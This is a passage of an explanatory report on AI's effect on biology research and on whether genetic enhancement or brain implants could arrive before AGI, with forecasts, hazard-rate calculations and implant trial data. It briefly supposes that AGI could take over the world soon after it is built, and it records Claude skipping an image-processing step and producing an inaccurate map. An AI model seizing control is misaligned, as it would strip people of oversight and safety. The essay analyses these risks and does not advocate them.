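Evo 2, an AI model released in 2025 by the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from all the main branches of life. Its developers left out viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms, to make misuse harder. In their tests on BRCA1, a gene in which some mutations greatly raise the risk of breast cancer, Evo 2 was more than 90% accurate at separating harmless mutations from potentially harmful ones.

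Google DeepMind trained AlphaGenome, also from 2025, on laboratory measurements of how genes behave. It predicts, among other things, how active the genes in a stretch of up to a million DNA letters will be in different tissues. Researchers run it once with a variant and once without, and take the difference as the variant's predicted effect. In DeepMind's own tests, it matched or beat the best rival model in 24 of 26 comparisons of this kind. AlphaGenome is probably more relevant to intelligence than Evo 2's BRCA1 test, because most of the variants that association studies link to intelligence lie outside protein-coding DNA and seem to act mainly by changing how active a gene is. DeepMind cautioned that it had not designed or validated the model for predictions from an individual's whole genome.

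These models can also generate new sequences. Researchers at the company Profluent trained a language model on more than a million natural CRISPR systems they had collected, then used it to generate new editing proteins. One of these, OpenCRISPR-1, differs by about 400 amino acids from the standard editing protein, which has fewer than 1,400. The team reported in 2025 that OpenCRISPR-1 edited human cells about as well as the standard protein and made fewer cuts in the wrong places.

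Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR editing, has joined the same effort. Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena* describes how her team used AI to design a TnpB, a tiny DNA-cutting enzyme of the family from which CRISPR's cutting proteins probably evolved. The designed enzyme binds and cuts DNA. Small editors are attractive because the harmless viruses that carry them into a patient's cells have little room.

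Better designs save time later because fewer fail. In *Arc Discoveries*, Patrick Collison reports success rates of up to 22% for Germinal, the Arc Institute's tool for designing antibodies, so a laboratory might screen a few dozen candidates instead of thousands. At 22%, testing ten designs gives a better than 90% chance of at least one success, whereas at one in a thousand, a 90% chance would take about 2,300 designs. Collison co-founded the institute and quotes the tool's best rate, but even at 2%, a laboratory would need only about 114 designs.

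### The laboratory

In November 2026, Anthropic published a second result, on vaults, hollow particles found by the thousand in human cells. Biologists discovered them in 1986 and still don't know what they do. *Investigating vault particles with Claude* (2026) presents the first three-dimensional structure of such a particle from prokaryotes, the simple cells that include bacteria. According to *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026), a Russian report on the study, the team searched 15 billion predicted proteins for relatives of the main vault protein, and Claude helped choose 44 genes to test in laboratory bacteria. Fifteen of these produced protein that the scientists could purify, and seven of the proteins formed particles resembling vaults. The protein they studied most closely, from a virus that infects bacteria, forms a shell of 96 copies, compared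 with 78 in a human vault.

Claude helped the team cut the purification of vaults from three days to 90 minutes. It also built the first complete structural model from microscope images in 34 hours, a job that normally takes weeks. But according to IT之家's *Anthropic 绘制出全球首个包含 96 个蛋白质副本的 3D 细菌库*, a Chinese report, an additive from one of Claude's protocols interfered with getting DNA into the cells and delayed the work by two weeks, about as much time as Claude saved on five purifications. Claude also skipped a standard step in processing the images and produced an inaccurate map, an error the scientists caught only by supervising it more closely.

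Outside biologists gave most of the credit to the experiments. Edward Marcotte, an evolutionary biochemist, thought the list of candidate proteins agreed with earlier research and the real advance was showing that some of them assemble into vaults. Yuzhen Ye of Indiana University said the project relied on traditional laboratory work at least as much as on AI. Mestre objected to this study as well, because he had been using Claude to write software that models how such proteins assemble. Anthropic again denies any influence.

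A faster protocol still needs someone to carry it out. Yuval Elani, who works on biochemical technologies at Imperial College London, told CNN that robots are nowhere near able to do the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct. Anthropic says it is investing in hardware that would let its agents operate laboratory equipment safely. Cells also take time to grow. If a culture needs a week, planning the experiment in a minute instead of a day saves only about a day.

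Gene editors for embryos are at this laboratory stage. The startup Origin Genomics is testing AI-designed editors on skin cells and on stem cells made from adult skin or blood, all carrying disease mutations. Its chief executive, Cathy Tie, showed an NPR reporter cells with a mutation for breast cancer. Some glowed a lighter green, which meant that the editor had entered them. The editor still has to repair the mutation without damaging anything else. At its launch, Origin Genomics said it would also work on reducing mosaicism, in which an edit takes hold in some of an embryo's cells but not others.

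### Animals, patients and regulators

AI can reduce the number of candidate treatments that scientists need to test in animals and help analyse the results. But a study of whether a treatment causes cancer in mice lasts about two years, because tumours take time to appear.

Human trials are slower still. The first approved therapy based on CRISPR, a treatment for sickle cell disease, reached the market in late 2023, eleven years after Doudna and her colleagues described the editing tool. American regulators recommend that developers of gene-editing treatments follow their patients for up to 15 years. AI can find suitable patients in hospital records and check data as they come in, but it can't shorten the follow-up period.

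Approval is a smaller part of the delay. The US Food and Drug Administration aims to review a standard application for a new drug in about ten months and an urgent one in about six. AI may speed up the paperwork for both applicants and the agency. After approval, a treatment still needs trained staff, factories and someone to pay for it. The sickle cell therapy costs about $2 million per patient in the United States and requires chemotherapy and weeks in hospital, so few people have received it.

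Some of this waiting is a choice. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene-editing drug that they and their partners had designed in about six months for his particular mutation. Regulators allowed it because he had a rare liver disease that often kills in infancy, and because the drug was for him alone. Regulators have little reason to hurry enhancement, because an embryo that would probably become a healthy child has much more to lose from a mistake.

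### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei made the best-known forecast about AI and biology in his October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* quotes its central prediction, that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. That period begins only when "powerful AI" exists, which Amodei defines as a system that is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can run as millions of copies and direct laboratory work. The results of 2026 therefore don't yet test the forecast. Shimabukuro (2026) stresses that Amodei explicitly allows for animal experiments and clinical trials, which software cannot replace with reasoning.

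Amodei's argument for such a large effect begins with the observation that a tiny number of researchers make most of the important discoveries, often the same people repeatedly. He infers that skill matters more than luck, so a large supply of skilled AI scientists should produce many more discoveries. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, quotes the observation in reading notes on the essay and finds this reasoning powerfully compelling. The argument is weaker than it looks, though, because successful researchers also attract money, equipment and the best students, which help them succeed again.

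The inference also says little about how long each discovery takes to reach people. Suppose a programme lasts *T* years, AI speeds up a share *f* of it by a factor *s*, and everything else goes on as before. The new length is

*T*′ = *T* × [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*]

If design and analysis take 30% of a ten-year programme and become ten times faster, those three years shrink to 0.3. The other seven years remain, so the programme takes 7.3 years, and it would still take seven if design and analysis were instant.

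| Share of the ten years that AI speeds up | Length if that share becomes ten times faster | Length if that share becomes instant |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.3 years | 7.0 years |
| 50% | 5.5 years | 5.0 years |
| 70% | 3.7 years | 3.0 years |
| 90% | 1.9 years | 1.0 year |

Amodei's forecast amounts to a tenfold speed-up. A single programme can become ten times faster only if AI speeds up the stages that take up at least 90% of its time, which would have to include most of the animal and human testing.

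The formula leaves out some ways AI could help. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never win approval, so a method that picked better candidates would avoid whole programmes that end in failure. Laboratories could also run many more programmes at once. With enough patients and money, ten times as many programmes would eventually yield ten times as many results a year, although the first results would come no sooner. Amodei adds that trials are slow largely because so many drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to 1/*d*², where *d* is the size of the effect, so a trial of a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients. Recruiting them would take less time, but each patient would still have to be followed for just as long.

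Lockwood quotes Amodei as open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Since 1,000 years in ten is the same average pace as 100 in one, he apparently expects some steps to take more than a year however intelligent the scientists are.

Ten years is long enough for one 7.3-year programme but not for two in a row. This weakens the forecast where one advance depends on what an earlier one did in patients, as has often happened in medicine. The forecast is more believable for questions that scientists can settle in cells within days or weeks, because AI could run hundreds of rounds of experiments in a decade. It is least believable for anything whose effects take decades to appear.

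### What this means for enhancement

Genetic enhancement of intelligence depends on both kinds of work. AI is likely to help most with identifying causal variants, few of which are known. An association study might link thirty neighbouring variants to intelligence without showing which of them matters. If a model like AlphaGenome predicts that only one of the thirty changes the activity of a gene in the developing brain, that variant becomes the most likely cause. But nobody knows how to calculate a variant's effect on IQ from its predicted effect on gene activity. Estimating the effect on IQ still requires collecting DNA and test results from very large numbers of people, although AI can use such data more efficiently.

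Better gene editors would matter a great deal because raising intelligence substantially would take hundreds of edits. If each edit had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a harmful mistake, 200 independent edits would have about an 18% chance of causing at least one. At one in 100,000 per edit, the chance falls to 0.2%. AI-designed proteins could help bring about such an improvement. So could discoveries that owe less to AI, such as the Arc Institute's "bridge editing", which according to Collison can precisely change stretches of up to a million letters in human cells without relying on the cell's unpredictable repair machinery.

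AI does not make a child grow up faster. Suppose that developing a safe procedure takes ten years and that researchers then wait twenty years to see how the first children turn out as adults. If AI made development ten times faster, the total would fall from 30 years to 21. Researchers could learn a good deal before the twenty years were up, since intelligence tests at the age of ten predict adult results fairly well. They would still have to wait to learn about disorders that usually begin later, such as schizophrenia, and about any effect on fertility.

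How well researchers can judge safety also depends on how many children they can follow. If none of 300 edited children has a particular problem, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand would take about 3,000 children. AI can analyse those records quickly, but it can't reduce the number of children needed to detect a rare harm.

### Could simulation replace some of the waiting?

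If a computer could predict how an edited embryo would develop, parents and regulators might not need to wait for a generation of children to grow up. Simulation has begun to replace some of the tests done before human trials. In 2025 the Food and Drug Administration announced a plan to phase out animal testing for antibody drugs and some other drugs, using computer models and lab-grown human tissue instead. Antibodies are a sensible place to start because companies have already tested many of them in people, so regulators can check predictions against the results.

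Predicting how even a single cell will behave is difficult. A 2025 comparison in *Nature Methods* tested several deep-learning models on predicting how cells respond when scientists switch genes on or off, and none outperformed very simple statistical baselines. Newer models may do better, but predicting how one cell responds over a few days is far easier than predicting how a brain develops over twenty years, as billions of cells interact with one another and with the child's experiences.

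The lack of data may be harder to overcome than the complexity. AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes, succeeded because laboratories had spent decades collecting accurate structures for it to learn from. No comparable data exist for people with hundreds of genetic edits. A simulation could learn from the natural variation among people alive today, and it might be reliable for a child within that range. But nobody could know whether it was right about a child well outside that range without waiting to see how such children developed.

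Simulation could still save time by ruling out harmful combinations of edits. Even a model that can't predict a child's intelligence could identify a combination that would probably disrupt the heart, and rejecting it on a computer would be quicker and kinder than discovering the problem in a child. Simulation would also become more useful as edited children grew up, because their health and test results would supply the data it had lacked. It will therefore probably do little to shorten the wait for the first generation of enhanced people, but it could shorten the wait for later generations considerably.

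## Could genetic enhancement arrive soon enough to matter?

If AI keeps improving at close to its recent pace, genetic enhancement will probably come too late to help people deal with it. Strongly enhanced children would start work in the 2060s or 2070s, and most forecasters expect machines to match human experts well before then. Enhancement would matter much more if AI progress stalled or governments halted it. Supporters of enhancement argue that even a modest chance of such a delay justifies speeding up enhancement research.

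### An explosion without machines?

The British philosopher David Pearce thinks that enhanced people could produce their own intelligence explosion. *The Biointelligence Explosion* (Pearce, 2012) describes people who rewrite their own genes, become more intelligent, and use that intelligence to rewrite their genes better, which is the same loop that Good described for machines.

Pearce thought that parents would select and later design their children's genes, and that those children would design even more intelligent children of their own. But he expected the gains to build up over "hundreds and perhaps thousands of years", too slowly to count as a Singularity.

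Simple arithmetic supports this concession. Suppose researchers need 20 years to develop a better procedure, the resulting children need 20 years to grow up, and each generation of researchers works twice as fast as the one before. The first four rounds would take 40, 30, 25 and 22.5 years, and no round could take less than 20 because the children would still have to grow up. Five rounds would take about 139 years, compared with 200 if nobody worked any faster. Repeated selection in a dish could increase the gain from each round, but it would not produce adult researchers any sooner.

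Pearce's fast version therefore depends on adults editing their own genes. His "biohackers" would begin with single genes and work up to hundreds. "Narrow" AI, software that is good at one kind of task, would simulate a change so the biohackers could adjust it and try again. They might also use stem cells to grow new neurons. He expected all this later in the century. In a revised web version, he called CRISPR editing a "gamechanger".

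One of Pearce's examples shows how hard this would be. In 1999, the neuroscientist Joe Tsien and his colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene for a receptor involved in learning. The mice learned better, but they were also more sensitive to pain. Pearce imagines a person who makes the same change and then adds a variant that dulls pain. He grants that such corrections would soon multiply, and relies on powerful software to keep track of them. No software can yet do this reliably, even for a single cell.

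Pearce also concedes that proper trials of radical enhancement would take decades. His biohackers avoid the wait by experimenting on themselves without ethics approval. They would still have to find out whether each edit had worked before making the next one, and one person's test results months after an edit are weak evidence.

He gave AI the role of an assistant partly because he believes that digital computers are not conscious and that full superintelligence requires consciousness. Even if he is right, this makes little difference to the timing, because a machine that could outperform every human scientist would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

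### Forty to fifty years

In November 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge estimated that the embryo route would take roughly 40 to 50 years at the least. Counting from 2025, that means about 2065 to 2075. He considered a plan that combined iterated embryo selection on an enormous scale with gene editing, and used artificial wombs to grow the chosen embryos. He allowed 15 to 30 years to get these technologies ready for wide use, and at least another 20 for the children to grow up, since even prodigies rarely make major contributions before their twenties. The new adults would then need some time to solve whatever problem people hoped they would solve.

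The first component is much less certain than the second. Laboratory-made eggs and sperm still work only in mice, and Millidge knew of no animal that had developed from fertilisation to birth in an artificial womb. But artificial wombs are needed only for very large numbers of children. A first group of a few thousand enhanced children could come from ordinary pregnancies, perhaps several years earlier.

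Benson-Tilsen, who runs a project to speed up this research, is more optimistic about development. In his *FAQ* (2026) on whether AGI is coming too soon for genetic enhancement to help, he argues that studies of living people have probably identified enough of the relevant variants. Researchers could therefore skip a trial generation and concentrate on stem cell methods, most of which they can test in animals. That could save decades, but only if regulators and parents accepted heavily selected or edited genomes without first seeing how such children turn out.

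Millidge also estimated how many enhanced people the world could produce. He assumed that each child would cost $100,000, about the current price of fertility treatment with a surrogate mother, and that the budget would be $1 trillion a year, on the scale of spending on AI data centres. That would pay for 10 million births a year, which he compared with the number in China. He thought millions of enhanced people would transform science and the economy even if none surpassed the most intelligent people who have ever lived.

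The division is right, but the price is doubtful. Ten million surrogate pregnancies a year would require about ten million surrogates, and nobody knows what an artificial womb would cost. Millidge acknowledged that his figure could be too high or too low, because the full procedure would be far more elaborate than today's fertility treatment but also more automated. The figure also excludes the cost of raising the child, which the US Department of Agriculture estimated at about $234,000 for a middle-income couple with a child born in 2015. If the same trillion dollars had to cover that too, it would pay for about 3 million children a year, which would still be an enormous programme.

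### What the AI forecasters are forecasting

AI forecasts are hard to compare with these dates because they concern different events. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists 14 common mistakes, including "forecasting very different things while using the same words". Another is treating what could happen as what will happen.

The most aggressive of the well-known forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which could automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028. Both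 forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, has separate questions for two kinds of general AI. The "weakly general" kind has to pass several tests of language, reasoning and game playing. The stronger kind has to pass a long, adversarial conversation test and assemble a complicated model car. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with strong forecasting records, defines AGI as AI that is better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

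| Event | Forecast | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher | probably 2027 | November 2026 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| Metaculus, general AI | October 2032 | July 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 2047, if before 2100 | June 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2050, if before 2100 | June 2026 |

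A child born at the end of 2026 would turn 20 at the end of 2046, just before the institute's two dates and long after all the others. Millidge's enhanced adults would arrive at least 15 years after even the experts' date. But the institute's median expert gives only an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with 2050 as the median date if AGI does come. Together these figures imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so by the panel's own estimates, AGI will more likely than not still be absent then.

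The aggressive forecasts have also moved a lot within a year. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. In August, the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving at about 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and Brendan Halstead still gave a 20% chance that the Automated Coder would not exist by 2035. Three months later, he and his colleagues thought that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

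A report by METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, changed their minds. Its researchers spent 11 weeks studying AI development at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI had sped up progress to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. In August, even with their most aggressive model, they had estimated less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

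Eli Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 in three months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. Lifland is a careful forecaster, but a median that moved this far so quickly could easily move again in either direction.

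### The argument for speeding it up anyway

Benson-Tilsen accepts that genetic enhancement would be almost useless if AGI came within 15 years, but argues that nobody should be sure it will. He defines AGI more strictly than most of the forecasters do, as a system that can reason well about unfamiliar problems, improve itself, and probably take over the world soon after someone builds it. Suppose enhanced people would eventually find a way to prevent such a takeover. If they found it in year 40 instead of year 50, they would save the world in every case where AGI would otherwise have arrived between those years.

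To put a number on this, he uses a hazard rate, which is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived already. With a constant hazard *h*, the chance of reaching year *t* without AGI is (1 − *h*)^*t*. The benefit of a rescue in year 40 instead of year 50 is therefore

benefit = (1 − *h*)^40 − (1 − *h*)^50

At 5% a year, the chance of reaching year 40 is 0.95^40, or 12.9%, and the chance of reaching year 50 is 7.7%, a difference of about 5 percentage points. At 10% a year, the chances are 1.5% and 0.5%, and the benefit falls to about 1 point.

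Benson-Tilsen thinks that reducing the risk of human extinction by even one percentage point would be very valuable, since it would save about 80 million lives in expectation, counting only people now alive. He adds that very few people work on human intelligence amplification, so one more person would make a larger difference there than in AI safety or regulation. He thinks that if AGI is only five years away, little that anyone does is likely to help unless alignment turns out to be easy.

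His earlier *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022) has a more detailed model. It allows 20 years after the enhancement method is ready before anyone is capable of solving alignment, then ten stages of research averaging two years each, for a total of about 40 years. With a 5% hazard, having the method in 5 years instead of 10 lowers the risk by 2.3 points, and having it in 10 years instead of 20 lowers it by 3.2. These reductions are smaller than 5 points partly because the answers come later.

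### How well do the sums hold up?

The calculations in the *FAQ* are correct, but they assume that AGI means disaster unless enhanced people intervene and that the intervention always works. Benson-Tilsen said in 2022 that readers should scale the results down to allow for the chance that AGI wouldn't cause disaster anyway and the chance that the intervention would fail. In *New cause area*, a shorter version of his case, he called some of the model's assumptions "rather questionable". If the intervention works one time in five, 5 points become 1. If the chance of disaster without it is also only 50%, that 1 point becomes half a point.

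Whether more intelligent people would reduce the danger at all is a separate question. The table assumes that AGI would be disastrous without them and shows, at several hazard rates, the effect of a lower chance that they prevent the disaster.

| Yearly hazard | Chance of reaching year 40 | Benefit if the rescue always works | Benefit if it works one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45% | 8.2 points | 1.6 points |
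| 5% | 13% | 5.2 points | 1.0 point |
| 10% | 1.5% | 1.0 point | 0.2 points |
| 20% | 0.01% | 0.01 points | 0.002 points |

Even with a 5% annual hazard and a rescue that never fails, AGI would arrive before year 40 about 87% of the time. Benson-Tilsen's example is consistent with this, but anyone who hears only that enhancement saves 5 points could easily miss it. Even if the laboratory work succeeded immediately, children born today would reach 20 before AGI only 36% of the time at a 5% hazard, and 12% of the time at 10%.

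The benefit is largest at a hazard of about 2.2% a year. If the hazard is lower, there is less danger to prevent, and if it is higher, AGI usually arrives before enhancement can help. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures, a 40% chance by 2050 and 80% by 2100, correspond to a hazard of almost exactly 2.2%. Someone who trusts that panel should therefore find Benson-Tilsen's argument about as strong as it can be, with a benefit of 8 points before any scaling down. The Metaculus date for general AI implies a hazard of about 11%, which reduces the benefit to less than 1 point.

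That comparison assumes a constant hazard, which is probably the least realistic part of the calculation. A person who expects AGI soon may still think it quite possible that today's methods will stop working. Suppose there is an even chance that these methods lead to AGI quickly, with a yearly hazard of 30%, or that they fail and the yearly hazard is 2%. The median arrival time is then about six years, much as it is with a constant 10%. But the benefit of a rescue ten years earlier is about 4 points instead of 1, and nearly all of it comes from the case in which current methods fail. The median date is therefore a poor guide to the value of enhancement, which depends more on the probability of a long delay.

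Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that some strategies are particularly valuable only if AI takes a certain length of time to arrive. Genetic enhancement is an extreme example. Even in Forethought's "long timelines" scenario, companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2045, about 20 years before Millidge's enhanced adults would arrive.

It is also unclear whether extra money and talent could bring the rescue forward by ten years, for example by cutting development from 25 years to 15. Benson-Tilsen acknowledged in 2022 that some readers would doubt this. A one-year gain is more plausible. At a 5% annual hazard, a rescue in year 39 instead of year 40 lowers the total risk by about 0.7 percentage points, or 0.14 if the rescue has a one-in-five chance of working.

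His 2022 model also treats the arrival of AGI and the progress of enhancement as independent. They are probably connected. AI that is good at biology would shorten the 15 to 30 years of development, and the same advances in AI would tend to raise the hazard. If AI cut development to three years, enhanced adults could start work in year 23. The chance of getting that far is 31% with a hazard of 5% a year, but 0.6% with a hazard of 20%.

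A commenter on *New cause area* proposed reversing the order by aligning AI first, then using it to develop enhancement quickly and safely. That would avoid the race. But people who, like Benson-Tilsen, think alignment is too hard for anyone now alive would expect the first step to fail.

### What a halt to AI would change

A long halt to AGI development would help genetic enhancement more than any plausible improvement in the biology. Suppose that governments stopped all progress towards AGI for 20 years while enhancement research continued, and that the hazard then returned to its old level. With a hazard of 5% a year, the chance of reaching year 40 would rise from 13% to 36%, and a rescue in year 40 instead of year 50 would add 14 percentage points to the chance of survival. With a hazard of 10%, the chance of reaching year 40 would rise from 1.5% to 12%, and the benefit of the earlier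 rescue would rise from 1 point to 8.

Benson-Tilsen notes that if enhancement is the only lasting solution, bringing it forward by a year helps as much as extending the halt by a year. This follows from the formula, because with a rescue in year *T* and a halt of *n* years, AGI has only *T* − *n* years to arrive. Subtracting one from *T* therefore has the same effect as adding one to *n*.

Benson-Tilsen regards a pause as a top priority and asks what people would do with it. He compares it to bailing water out of a leaking boat, which gives the crew more time but does not mend the hull. A long halt would give enhanced children time to grow up, and he hopes that as adults they might solve alignment, find ways to keep a ban in force, or persuade society not to take the risk. The case for enhancement is stronger with a halt than without one. But the halt would have to last for decades, and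 governments would have to enforce it for most of that time before any enhanced adults could contribute.

Delaying superintelligence has its own dangers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that a delay lowers the total risk to humanity's survival only if AI is dangerous compared with the other threats humanity would face in the meantime. If companies kept building computer chips during a halt, developers could also scale up rapidly once it ended. The danger would then be higher after the halt than before it, and enhanced people who were not ready in time would have lost much of the advantage the halt gave them.

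Enhancement might slow AI down in another way. Companies justify building AGI partly by the abundance it would bring, and Benson-Tilsen suggests that a credible plan to get similar benefits from more intelligent people would weaken their case. He doubts the effect would be large, because many AGI developers also want money and status.

### Does the progress of 2026 answer his doubts?

Benson-Tilsen objects to being more than 80% confident that AGI will arrive within 15 years. An 80% chance over 15 years corresponds to a constant chance of about 10% each year that AGI will arrive if it hasn't already, a rate he describes as extremely aggressive.

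He gives two main reasons for doubt. First, he thinks AI systems have gained most of their abilities by copying human work. In his view, they do well where there is plenty of human data, but they need far more examples than a person does to learn something new, and they are worse at inventing good concepts. If so, their rapid progress would be weak evidence that they can think for themselves. Second, he expects AI to contribute little to the most important AI research, because writing code was never what limited that research.

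METR's findings at Anthropic count against Benson-Tilsen's second reason. The Indian Express says METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. The whole process has become twice as fast, but not because AI is doing the research alone. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, as saying METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Benson-Tilsen could fairly reply that those are the contributions he had in mind.

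Outsiders cannot settle the matter from the published evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it could be read in more than one way. Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them around 12 times as productive, but its models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Exaggeration probably explains some of that gap. Some of it may also exist because research depends on things other than labour, such as computing power for experiments, which would be good news for anyone hoping for a slower AI transition.

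The evidence from 2026 also weakens his first reason, though less clearly. AI systems have solved research-level mathematical problems for which nobody had a solution to copy. A commenter on the *FAQ* pointed out that developers can train a model by rewarding success on tasks they do not know how to solve, so the model can acquire skills that were not in its human data. The commenter thought that this would still be slow, because each new skill requires another round of training, and that finding a faster method might take many years. Neither point shows that current systems learn from as few examples as people do.

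Measurements differ on how far AI's progress on tests carries over to ordinary work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded from METR's tests of public models that skills useful for AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) looked at real research tasks inside OpenAI. The length of those tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's measurements would predict. Naam's figures may be a better guide to how soon AI could run a whole research programme, because tests favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong and real projects are messier. However, his figures cover only one company over a few months.

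On balance, the year's evidence makes AGI within 15 years more likely than it seemed in 2025, and anyone who assumed a 5% hazard then should probably assume a higher one now. The evidence mainly concerns how quickly current methods might succeed. It is a much weaker guide to how long AGI would take if they failed, which is the case where enhanced children would have time to grow up.

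## Could brain implants and other adult methods keep people level with machines?

Brain implants can now restore speech and computer use to some paralysed people, but none of the trials described here has made a healthy person better at reasoning. People hope implants will do so because a treatment for adults could help scientists already at work, whereas enhanced children need about twenty years to grow up. Benson-Tilsen, who favours the genetic route, accepts this argument in his *FAQ*. He would probably join an adult programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project if one existed. Without one, he expects adult methods to take decades too.

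### Reading and writing

A brain-computer interface can read from the brain by recording its activity or write to it by stimulating it. Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses. A fine electrode inside the brain can pick up the pulses of individual neurons nearby, while an electrode on the surface records the combined activity of many. Surface electrodes may disturb less tissue and give steadier recordings over the years, according to *Stable speech BCI performance during slow progression of ALS*, but they record less detail.

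The best-documented system for reading belongs to a 45-year-old man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe how it works. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls the muscles of speech. When he tries to talk, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds how likely it is that he is attempting each of the sounds of English. A language model then searches a vocabulary of 125,000 words for the likeliest sentence. In general, such a decoder looks for the word sequence *W* with the highest value of

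score(*W*) = log *P*(signals | *W*) + *α* log *P*(*W*)

The first term measures how well the sentence fits the brain signals, and the second how plausible it is as English. The constant *α* sets the balance between them. The second term can help recover a word when the signal is poor, but it can also turn an unusual sentence into an ordinary one that the speaker didn't intend.

The system replaces the man's muscles but does none of his reasoning. Its electrodes detect his attempts to move his mouth, so he has to decide what to say before it can help.

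The 2026 review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* points out that speech implants only record brain activity. Doctors already use other implants to send signals into the brain, such as those that stimulate deep regions to reduce the tremor of Parkinson's disease. The closest anyone has come to improving thought this way is probably a 2018 experiment by Robert Hampson and his colleagues, who stimulated the hippocampus, a region needed for forming memories, in a few epilepsy patients who already had electrodes there. The patients' scores on memory tests rose by about 35%. That is impressive, but many people with epilepsy have impaired memory. Remembering a picture is also much simpler than solving a problem, and nobody knows what pattern of stimulation would give a person a new idea.

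### What the trials have achieved

Over nearly two years, the man in Card's study used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours and kept a full-time job. His carers set it up in about 20 minutes each day, and he could then use it for up to 19 hours. He communicated nearly two million words at an average of 56 a minute. By his own strict ratings, the system got 53% of his sentences exactly right without correction. He corrected another 13% and rated 26% as mostly correct.

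Card and colleagues also report word accuracy above 99%, but they measured this in tests where the participant read sentences from a screen and tried to say them aloud, at about 31 words a minute. When he only mouthed the words, he reached 50 a minute and accuracy fell to 96.5%. He preferred mouthing in daily life because it tired him less.

He received his implant in a trial run by BrainGate, a research programme in which two other paralysed people typed by trying to move their fingers as if on a keyboard. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports that the faster of the two typed 22 words a minute, with 1.6% of words wrong. According to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, that participant had a spinal cord injury and could still speak, so dictation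 software would have been faster. The other participant, who had ALS and couldn't speak, typed more slowly but had much more to gain from an implant.

| Method | Words per minute | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | about 150 | |
| Typing on a computer keyboard | about 50 | |
| Typing on a phone | about 36 | |
| Speech implant, daily use (Card and colleagues) | 56 | 53% of sentences exactly right at once |
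| Speech implant, mouthed test sentences (Card and colleagues) | 50 | 3.5% of words |
| Speech implant, voiced test sentences (Card and colleagues) | 31 | under 1% of words |
| Attempted finger typing (Brown University) | 22 | 1.6% of words |
| Older speech implant (*From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*) | 78 | 25% of words |

Neuralink, the company Elon Musk co-founded in 2016, has implanted the most people recently. Its device sits in the skull, sends data wirelessly and records through flexible threads that a surgical robot inserts. Neuralink counted 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by November. That month, American regulators let it begin a pivotal trial in people with ALS. This kind of late-stage trial can support an application to sell a device. Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that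 permission for the trial is not approval of the implant. The company did not announce how many people would take part or for how long.

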